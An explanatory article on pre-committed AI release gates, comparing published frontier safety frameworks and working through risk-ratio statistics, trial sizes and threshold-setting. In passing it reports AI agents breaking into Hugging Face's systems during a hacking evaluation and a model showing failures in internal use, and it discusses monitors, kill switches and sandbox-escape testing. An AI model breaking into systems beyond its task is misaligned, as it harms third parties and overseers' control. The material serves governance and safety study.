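# Hard gates for AI deployment: thresholds fixed in advance that stop a release

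## What a hard gate is and why it is fixed in advance

A hard gate is a checkpoint that stops an AI system from moving to its next stage of development or use unless it meets a condition written down beforehand. The condition is usually a limit on risk, and if a test shows a risk above that limit, the system does not advance. Other industries have used such rules for decades. Nuclear reactors shut down when an instrument reading passes a set value, and stock exchanges suspend trading after a large enough fall. AI developers began publishing their own versions in 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because its own policy required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

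### The pipeline and where it can stop

A developer first trains a large neural network on text and other data, then trains it further on tasks. This further training often uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Staff use the finished model inside the company before customers get it. This sequence is the model's pipeline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a model can reach, because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). Once staff or customers have access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

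A developer can stop a model during training, before internal use, before release or after release. OpenAI stopped models during training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a test of hacking skill in July. It stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept a larger run on hold until 28 August.

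The checkpoint before internal use is easier to miss because nothing public happens there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had passed this checkpoint but then showed failures in limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. Before release, OpenAI held back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After release, Astra runs under monitors that halt activity they classify as potentially unauthorised. A developer can also withdraw a whole model after release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided for replacing a model already on sale with a weaker one in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

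A single gate just before release would come too late for some harms, though it would be simpler. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, with no customer involved. Someone can also steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to sell. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download, the release gate is the last possible gate, because nobody can recall the copies.

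### Hard gates and soft gates

A soft gate can use the same test and limit as a hard gate, but a bad result only starts a discussion. If that discussion ends without a decision, the model still launches on schedule unless somebody cancels the release, whereas a hard gate blocks the release until somebody shows that the condition holds.

OpenAI adopted a small-scale hard gate in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that when the company's monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The teams have to carry out the pause themselves, so the rule works only if they follow it.

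Published policies vary a good deal in how firmly they commit a company to stopping. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, writes that it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind lists conditions under which it will deem a risk acceptable, but introduces them with "for example", which leaves room for others. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision to release and may accept whatever risk remains.

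Whether a gate is hard doesn't depend on how strict its threshold is. xAI's limit for dishonesty on the MASK benchmark is a rate below 1 in 2, so a model that lied in 49 tests out of 100 would pass. A numerical threshold doesn't make a gate hard either, since xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds.

### The parts of a gate

Any gate of this kind has seven parts, and a reader who wants to judge one can go through them in order.

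1. The measure is the quantity that the rule concerns, such as how far a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon. Most AI policies use a stand-in: they describe something the model can do and treat that ability as a sign of risk.
2. The threshold is the value of the measure at which a stated action becomes obligatory.
3. The test produces the value. The rule has to say who runs it, when, and how hard they try to draw out the model's full ability. Microsoft's policy calls for a first-line check at least every six months. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.
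4. The stopping mechanism keeps the model from moving on. It may be a manager's signature or a machine, like the Control Room that, in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), can stop a research job within 35 seconds.
5. The approval is the act that opens the gate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an internal Safety Advisory Group the task of recommending safeguards, while the company's leadership decides.
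6. The override is a decision to proceed although the gate says stop. Some rules provide for one openly, and in others it hides inside the approval, as when the person who approves may also accept leftover risk.
7. The last part is whatever binds the organisation to its own rule on the day the rule becomes expensive: publication, a board, an auditor, a contract or a law.

A fault in one part of a hard gate can make the other parts ineffective. For example, a precise threshold and a careful test achieve little if one executive can approve the release, override the result and rewrite the policy.

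### Why the limit comes before the results

By the week of a launch, a company has spent the training budget and told customers a date, and hundreds of people have put a year of work into a model they are proud of. The test results that then arrive are rarely clear. A model that seems to have a dangerous ability may only have memorised similar problems, while one that seems to lack it may show it when testers rephrase the request or provide better tools. Because everyone involved gains from a favourable reading, even an honest team will find memorisation a persuasive explanation for a bad result and will not spend long looking for a hidden ability after a good one.

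AI companies clearly face substantial financial and competitive pressure not to pause. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays in its research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI complained of losing ground to competitors because of its pause, without being able to know whether they applied comparable standards. California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This is a plaintiff's claim, and OpenAI's decision to pause is some evidence against it.

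A limit the company chose a year earlier avoids most of this, because nobody knew then which model would fail or by how much, so nobody had a particular release to protect.

Pre-commitment is when people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly when the time comes. Ulysses does this in the old story when his ship has to pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they row on. A gambler who leaves his bank card at home is also using pre-commitment.

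The comparison also shows a weakness in company rules. The sailors who tied Ulysses up could not hear the song, but the people who enforce a company's rules often own shares in it, and they can undo the rules by publishing a new version of the policy. Anthropic, for example, promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, and later dropped the promise.

A serious objection to fixing limits in advance is that the people who set them know less than the people who will have to apply them. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework as its models approached the highest thresholds in it, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Three years is a long time in this field, so a revision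 may well have been due. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is revising a limit because it has learned something or because it wants a model to pass, and this is hardest to tell when a model is close to the limit. A gate can be revised and still bind if looser limits apply only to models that nobody has tested yet.

### If-then commitments and frontier safety frameworks

Most AI developers that have written gates have used a form that Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls it an if-then commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." This is a gate because the developer also promises to delay deployment, and if necessary development, until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, but he openly acknowledges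 its limits.

In his main example, the "if", which he calls a tripwire, is that the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. His notes specify that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

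Nobody can test that tripwire directly, because doing so would mean having novices try to build the weapon. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

In his account, writing the rule early not only protects against temptation but also gives security and safeguards teams a target to build towards, which matters when the safeguards take longer to build than the model. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can also agree to the same rule, because it requires safeguards soon if dangerous AI arrives soon and otherwise requires little beyond testing.

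Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation would have to follow. He also allowed for an escape clause that lets a developer abandon its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building something more capable. The clause is understandable, but it releases developers from their commitments under competitive pressure, which the commitments are meant to withstand.

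A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes such commitments. It lists the severe risks the developer tests for, its thresholds, and the safeguards it requires at each threshold. The first appeared in September 2023. More companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul the next year, and METR had counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also asks developers to specify risk thresholds in advance, tie safeguards to each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are missing.

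OpenAI's revised framework, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds that determine when safeguards are required. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards during development too.

OpenAI applied the second threshold to Astra. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that the model might have Critical hacking ability and slowed its development. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, announced that the safeguards were sufficient, and cleared the model for release. The condition was met and the required response followed, causing a real delay. But the case is less clear evidence that such rules work than it appears, because the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI a separate reason to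 pause. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI also had to halt until it had specified what Critical safeguards would be. It had fixed the threshold in advance, but it set some of the standards for its larger training runs while those runs were waiting.

### One release, from start to finish

Fernhill, an invented company, publishes a rule in January, while its new model is still in training. Testers will give 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. They will give another 100 novices the same task with the model's help. The threshold is a success rate in the second group that is 1.5 times the rate in the first.

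In June an outside laboratory runs the test. Twelve novices succeed without the model and 24 succeed with it, a ratio of 2, so the model fails. Fernhill's servers block any release without a signed certificate, and the launch, nine days away, cannot go ahead. The chief executive asks for an override, which the rule allows only if the full board votes for it and publishes its reasons. The board refuses. She cannot raise the limit to 2.5 either, because a contract with Fernhill's insurer forbids any change to the rule between a failed test and a release.

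Engineers spend five weeks on better filters. The laboratory recruits a new group of novices and finds 12 successes without the model and 15 with it, a ratio of 1.25. Two reviewers from outside the product team check the data and sign the certificate. The model goes on sale in August.

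## The risk ratio: what is divided by what

Fernhill's gate took the share of novices who succeeded with its model and divided it by the share who succeeded without it. Statisticians call the result a relative risk. If p₁ is the rate of harm among people who have the system and p₀ is the rate among people who don't, then

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

A value of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a value of 2 means harm is twice as common with it. People who write about AI usually call this effect uplift. Some mean the ratio, while others mean the difference p₁ − p₀, the absolute increase in risk. Fernhill's first test gave a ratio of 2 and a difference of 12 percentage points. A rise from one case in a million to two in a million also gives a ratio of 2, so a reader can learn very little from the ratio alone about how much harm to expect.

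### Relative, absolute and marginal risk

A large practical advantage of relative risk is that the number of attackers cancels out. If A people attempt something harmful each year, the expected number of successes is A × p₁ with the system and A × p₀ without it, so dividing one by the other removes A. Nobody knows A, but a gate on relative risk doesn't need it as long as the system doesn't lead more people to try. Testers can also use a harmless stand-in task if the model helps with it about as much as it would with the real one.

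Both rates need to be defined before the test. "Without the system" could mean with a search engine or with last year's AI models, and each gives a different p₀. "With the system" could mean the product that customers get or the same model with its safeguards switched off. Fernhill's engineers cut the success rate from 24 to 15 in 100 by adding filters, without changing the underlying model. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filters, and the ratio would then still be 2.

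Another kind of gate divides the estimated risk by the most risk the rule allows:

risk over limit = R / L

Here R might be the expected number of deaths or successful attacks in a year, and L is the tolerable number. The gate opens if R/L is 1 or less. This limits absolute risk, the amount of harm itself, which is closer to what most people care about. It is also much harder to estimate, because the calculation again includes A. Somebody also has to choose L, which is a separate problem.

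Marginal risk compares a new model with the systems that people can already use:

marginal ratio = risk with the new model added / risk with existing systems alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes an argument that a developer's own systems look less risky given the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The policy also requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from models that rivals already sell. A company can cite that small addition as a reason to proceed with such a model.

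Fernhill's first test can show how much the three ratios differ. Suppose a third group of 100 novices had used the best rival models already on the market, and 20 had succeeded. Suppose also that Fernhill tolerates at most 10 successful attempts a year at the real weapon-making step, and that the success rates in the test carry over to real attempts.

| Ratio | Calculation | Limit | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
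| Relative risk | 24% / 12% = 2.0 | 1.5 | Closed |
| Marginal risk | 24% / 20% = 1.2 | 1.5 | Open |
| Risk over limit, 30 attempts a year | 7.2 / 10 = 0.72 | 1 | Open |
| Risk over limit, 50 attempts a year | 12 / 10 = 1.2 | 1 | Closed |

The model is the same in every row. A company that could choose its ratio after seeing the results could easily find one that allowed the release, so the rule has to set both the denominator and the limit in advance.

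The last two rows differ only in a guess about how many people will try. With 50 attempts a year, the rival models alone bring the expected number of successes to 10, so any new model that helped at all would fail. That may be right if the aim is to keep total harm below a fixed level. But it puts the whole burden on whoever releases last, and Fernhill would object that its model adds only two successes to a total that others created.

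### The twofold limit in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy uses a numerical ratio of speeds rather than risks. The danger is that AI systems take over AI research and capabilities then improve faster than anyone can assess them. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities improve, or look set to improve, at double the baseline rate and automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling.

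The policy defines the doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress is an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold, because the two ninefold gains multiply.

Anthropic has had more trouble choosing the baseline than choosing the number. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this replaced two earlier thresholds, the lower of which was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model can now do all of that work without crossing any research threshold.

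Readers then noticed that "doubling" could refer either to the pace at which AI capabilities improve or to the productivity of the people improving them. In April, Anthropic (2026) settled on the pace of capabilities. This is the more demanding reading, because researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily make progress twice as fast. For example, they may still have to wait for computing power.

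In July Anthropic addressed a harder case. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some scale. The easy improvements then run out, so that people working alone would now manage only 5 points, but AI assistance restores the pace to 10. The ratio is 1 if the current pace is divided by the past pace, and 2 if it is divided by the pace people could now manage alone. The threshold is supposed to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and Anthropic decided that this case would not cross it, reasoning that the trend could well continue at its old pace as long as the slowdown kept offsetting the help from AI.

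Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but the case it describes may be real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results released with the model on 1 September, reports that staff use of recent models has done much to keep progress at its present pace. Under the July wording, the measured ratio could stay near 1 while Anthropic came to depend on AI for a growing share of its research. The part of the threshold about replacing researchers would be met only once AI had replaced them completely.

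In that document, Anthropic says it sees no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, the same conclusion it reached about Claude Opus 5 in July. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. All three scores lie above the line that fits Anthropic's older models, and Anthropic attributes this to a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview that raised the line without making it steeper. This could be right, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00, several times wider than the gaps between these models, so it is hard to tell one jump from a steeper slope with only a few releases.

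The other evidence is internal measures of research speed, many of which Anthropic redacts from its public reports, so outsiders learn that the ratio is below 2 but can't check how far below. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic describes its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that it was still under the threshold. METR's outside test of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quotes, found above-trend gains in some abilities relevant to AI research. METR suspected that these gains were not enough for a drastic acceleration, but it was not checking compliance with the threshold.

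Anthropic also concedes that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration. A gate that relies on them would close late. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't necessarily stop a release, because the policy obliges Anthropic to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

None of these thresholds is a numerical limit on relative risk. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This describes a relative risk but gives no number for "significantly". xAI's published limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 are rates that are not compared with a baseline, and OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels in words.

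### Estimates and upper bounds

A developer that did set a numerical limit on relative risk would have to decide how to treat uncertainty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public data showing why this matters. In the summer of 2025, the team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks, and dropouts counted as not completing them.

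Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.79. Taken at face value, this means the models made people slightly less likely to succeed, but two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials.) The results are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

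The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. The model estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This second interval is a credible interval, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it if the model's assumptions hold. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. For completing the three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

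A gate with a limit of 2 would open if its rule used the best estimate, since 0.79, 1.32 and 1.42 are all below 2, but stay closed if the rule used the upper end of the interval, since 2.35 and 2.62 are both above 2. With a limit of 2.5, even the upper-end rule would be ambiguous, because the gate would open on the model's figure for the core tasks (2.35) and stay closed on its figure for a typical task (2.62). Hong and colleagues did the pooled analysis after the trial and say so, which is acceptable in research, but a gate's analysis has to be fixed before the trial. Otherwise, whoever chose the analysis would also be choosing the result.

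A weaker rule would close the gate only if a trial showed a statistically significant increase in harm. This trial would easily pass that rule, as would almost any small trial, so a company could improve its chances by recruiting fewer people. A gate on the upper bound instead gives developers a reason to pay for more participants, because a larger trial narrows the interval.

A gate on the upper bound may delay harmless models for a long time while enough data is collected. Fernhill's second test opened the gate with an estimate of 1.25, but a standard calculation from its 15 and 12 successes gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 2.5, so a gate on the upper bound would have stayed closed. At the same success rates, Fernhill would have needed about 1,500 novices in each group to bring the upper bound down to 1.5. That would be expensive, though perhaps not unreasonably so for a company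 that can afford to train a frontier model.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each step or to the whole job. Three independent steps, each with a ratio of 1.42, would have a combined ratio of about 2.9. The estimate for the three core tasks together is much lower, at 1.32, probably in part because the same capable people tend to succeed at every step. A developer can't safely assume in advance that this will happen, and a limit of 2 per step could permit a much larger increase over many steps.

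A developer could not use any of these figures to clear a 2026 model for release. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They expect both the models and novices' skill in using them to change. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The trial is still useful for planning the size of the next one, because it shows how few people may finish a realistic task.

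### When a test finds no failures

For some harms, testers hope to see no events. They might run a model through thousands of tasks and check whether it ever tries to leave its sandbox. If it never does, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate could still be above zero.

The rule of three gives an upper bound. Suppose the true chance of a failure is p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

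(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3 / n

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials. These figures assume that the developer fixed the number of trials beforehand and didn't repeat the test until a run had no failures.

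Running 30,000 trials is feasible when each one is a prompt that a computer sends and scores, but not when each one requires a person in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each participant, so 30,000 participants would need 4.7 million hours. For the harms that most worry biosecurity experts, researchers can therefore use human trials to compare success rates of a few percent or more, but not to show that a rate is tiny.

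Automated trials have a different weakness. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, but 30,000 slight variations on one prompt may amount to only a few hundred independent tests. Attackers also don't pick prompts at random. If one phrasing in 50,000 gets past the safeguards, 30,000 trials will find no failures more than half the time, but someone who finds that phrasing can use it every day and post it online. The bound is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

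### Where ratios mislead

A very small baseline can make a ratio look alarming. If a model raises the chance of some harm from 1 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million, the relative risk is 5 and the absolute increase is 4 in 10 million. That increase might be acceptable if the harm is a minor fraud but not if it is a pandemic. Small baselines also make the ratio unstable, as two extra successes in Hong's trial showed, and if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

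The marginal ratio has a worse problem, because its baseline rises whenever somebody releases a model. Suppose every new model makes a harmful project 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the best model before it did, and every developer has a marginal limit of 1.5. Every model passes, but after five releases the project is 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. This can happen without any developer being careless, because each release changes little on its own.

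A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred or so leading specialists. A footnote in the policy gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Against that baseline, five successive 1.4-fold increases would show up as a 5.4-fold increase. The objection is that a fixed baseline can stop a release that would make almost no practical difference, because people who want the capability can already get it elsewhere. This objection is strongest when a rival has published its model's weights for anyone to download, and weaker when the rival's model sits behind filters or the rival could still withdraw it.

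Ratios also leave out the number of users. With N users and a yearly baseline rate of p₀, the extra harm is

N × p₀ × (relative risk − 1)

Even when the harms are equally serious, a gate on relative risk can stop a product that adds few cases and pass one that adds many. A chatbot might have 400 million users, 1 in 100,000 of whom would suffer a given harm each year without it. A relative risk of 1.05 would pass almost any gate, yet it means 200 additional cases a year. A specialist tool with 50 users, a baseline of 1 in 1,000 and a relative risk of 10 would fail almost any gate, although it adds only about one case every two years.

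A better trial before launch can't solve this, because a developer would need more than 300 million people in each group to distinguish a ratio of 1.05 from 1 at that baseline. For rare harms in a very popular product, the release is the first test large enough, and the developer will see the effect only if it records such harms and has something to compare them with. Low failure rates can mislead in the same way. A model that passes 30,000 trials without a failure may still fail once in 10,000 requests, and a service that handles 100 million requests a day would then fail 10,000 times a day.

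## Setting the threshold

Fernhill's gate closed at a ratio of 1.5, but the company could as easily have chosen 1.2 or 3. One way to choose a threshold is to compare two possible mistakes, releasing a model that goes on to do serious harm and holding back a model that would have done none.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a release causes serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of a needless delay. If the developer goes ahead, its expected loss is p × H. If it halts, it loses D whenever the model was in fact harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × D. Halting is cheaper when

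p × H > (1 − p) × D

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (D + H) > D, so the developer should halt when

p > D / (D + H)

Suppose a delay would cost Fernhill $20 million and the accident it fears would cost $1.98 billion. The limit on the chance of an accident is then 20 / (20 + 1,980), which is 1%. Fernhill should hold back a model that has a 2% chance of causing the accident, even though the model is very probably harmless.

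Fernhill's accountants can estimate D fairly well from lost sales. H is much closer to a guess, and the limit is very sensitive to it. This is what happens if the true figure might be ten times lower or higher:

| Cost of the harm | H / D | Halt when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $198 million | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| $1.98 billion | 99 | 1.0% |
| $19.8 billion | 990 | 0.1% |

Fernhill should base the limit on the average of H rather than the middle row, because the expected loss depends on that average. If Fernhill thinks the three figures equally likely, the average is about $7.3 billion and the limit is 0.27%. The worst case accounts for most of the average, so being unsure how bad the harm could be is a reason for a stricter limit.

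The formula also assumes that a delay removes the danger. If five weeks of work on filters would remove only half of it, halting prevents only half as much harm and the limit rises to about 2%. This means tolerating more risk from a model that is harder to fix, which seems perverse. However, a developer with no fix in sight is deciding whether to release the model at all, and should compare the remaining harm with the whole value of the product.

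The limit also depends on whose losses count. Suppose Fernhill would pay only 1% of the damage and strangers would bear the rest. If it counted only its own losses, its H would be $19.8 million and its limit would be about a 50% chance of disaster. This is a good argument for having someone else set the limit, as usually happens in older industries.

### Tolerable risk in aviation and nuclear power

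Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, look at four industries. In each one, government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they stay within it. Every company of the same type in a country faces the same rules. The limits themselves take quite different forms:

| Industry | Example of a regulator | Form of the limit |
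|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large radioactive release less than once in a million |
| Aviation | US Federal Aviation Administration | Critical system failures less than once in a billion flight hours |
| Food | US Food and Drug Administration | Maximum pesticide residues and acceptable daily intakes of chemicals |
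| Medicines | Danish Medicines Agency | Benefits to patients weighed against harms, with the balance reviewed as data arrive after release |

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so a hundred reactors exactly at the American limit would average one core-damage accident a century. France sets its limit ten times lower, at one per 100,000 reactor-years.

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face from everything else. The Commission presented this as a goal to guide its own rules, a weaker standard than the requirement on operators that Behrens and Özcan describe.

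AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems, explains the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours. The guidance calls the number 100 arbitrary. Evidently, a limit can be useful without a perfect derivation, as long as every manufacturer has to meet the same one.

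No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by flying, because by the rule of three that would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often the parts fail. If two hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This works because the industry has records of part failures, and because engineers can check whether a single event, such as a fire, could disable both systems.

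Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies less on numbers. An operator must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is acceptably safe. It must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable and that the cost of reducing them further would be disproportionate to the benefit. In the formula, this gives harm extra weight. If operators had to spend up to ten times the expected benefit, a limit of 1% would become 0.1%.

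Several industries adopted safety rules only after disasters. The United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed, and modern drug regulation followed the thalidomide scandal. AI companies mostly still set their own limits, although OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that leading developers share thresholds.

### Why AI developers set capability thresholds

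Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish two kinds of limit in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model must not raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold, usually used in its place, is an ability that the developer treats as too dangerous without further safeguards. Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded but harder to apply, so they recommend that companies write them down, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

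Fernhill could do this with figures it already has. It tolerates at most 10 successful attempts a year at the weapon-making step. If it expects 50 attempts a year, it can tolerate a success rate of at most 20% among people who have the model. "No more than 20 novices in 100 succeed" is a capability threshold that a laboratory can test, and anyone can see which assumptions produced it.

One objection is that the assumptions are too weak. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from 20 to 200, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 5%. AI developers have no record of the catastrophes they are trying to prevent, whereas aviation regulators had decades of accidents to count. A calculated number may also look more authoritative than it is, and a company that wants to release a model can lower its estimate of the number of attackers more easily than it can change a laboratory result.

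This is a strong reason not to approve a release on a risk estimate alone, but a weaker reason to skip the estimate altogether. A company that picks a threshold of 20% because it sounds cautious has still accepted some number of successful attacks, but without an estimate, nobody can see or dispute that number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI, that an explicit tolerance lets others see when a company later weakens its standards.

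A bare capability threshold also doesn't adjust when outside conditions change. If attempts rise from 50 a year to 100, Fernhill's limit should fall from 20% to 10%, even if the model hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve developers and gave ten of them a score of 10% or less for monitoring outside changes, such as more capable attackers.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 shows how a developer writes capability thresholds in practice. OpenAI tracks three areas in which it thinks AI could cause severe harm, by which it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels:

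| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full making of a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
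| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The 2021 and 2024 baselines are fixed, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

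When a model reaches the High level in any of the three areas, OpenAI requires security controls against theft. For biology and hacking, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and for hacking, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The rule that halts development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards also applies in all three areas.

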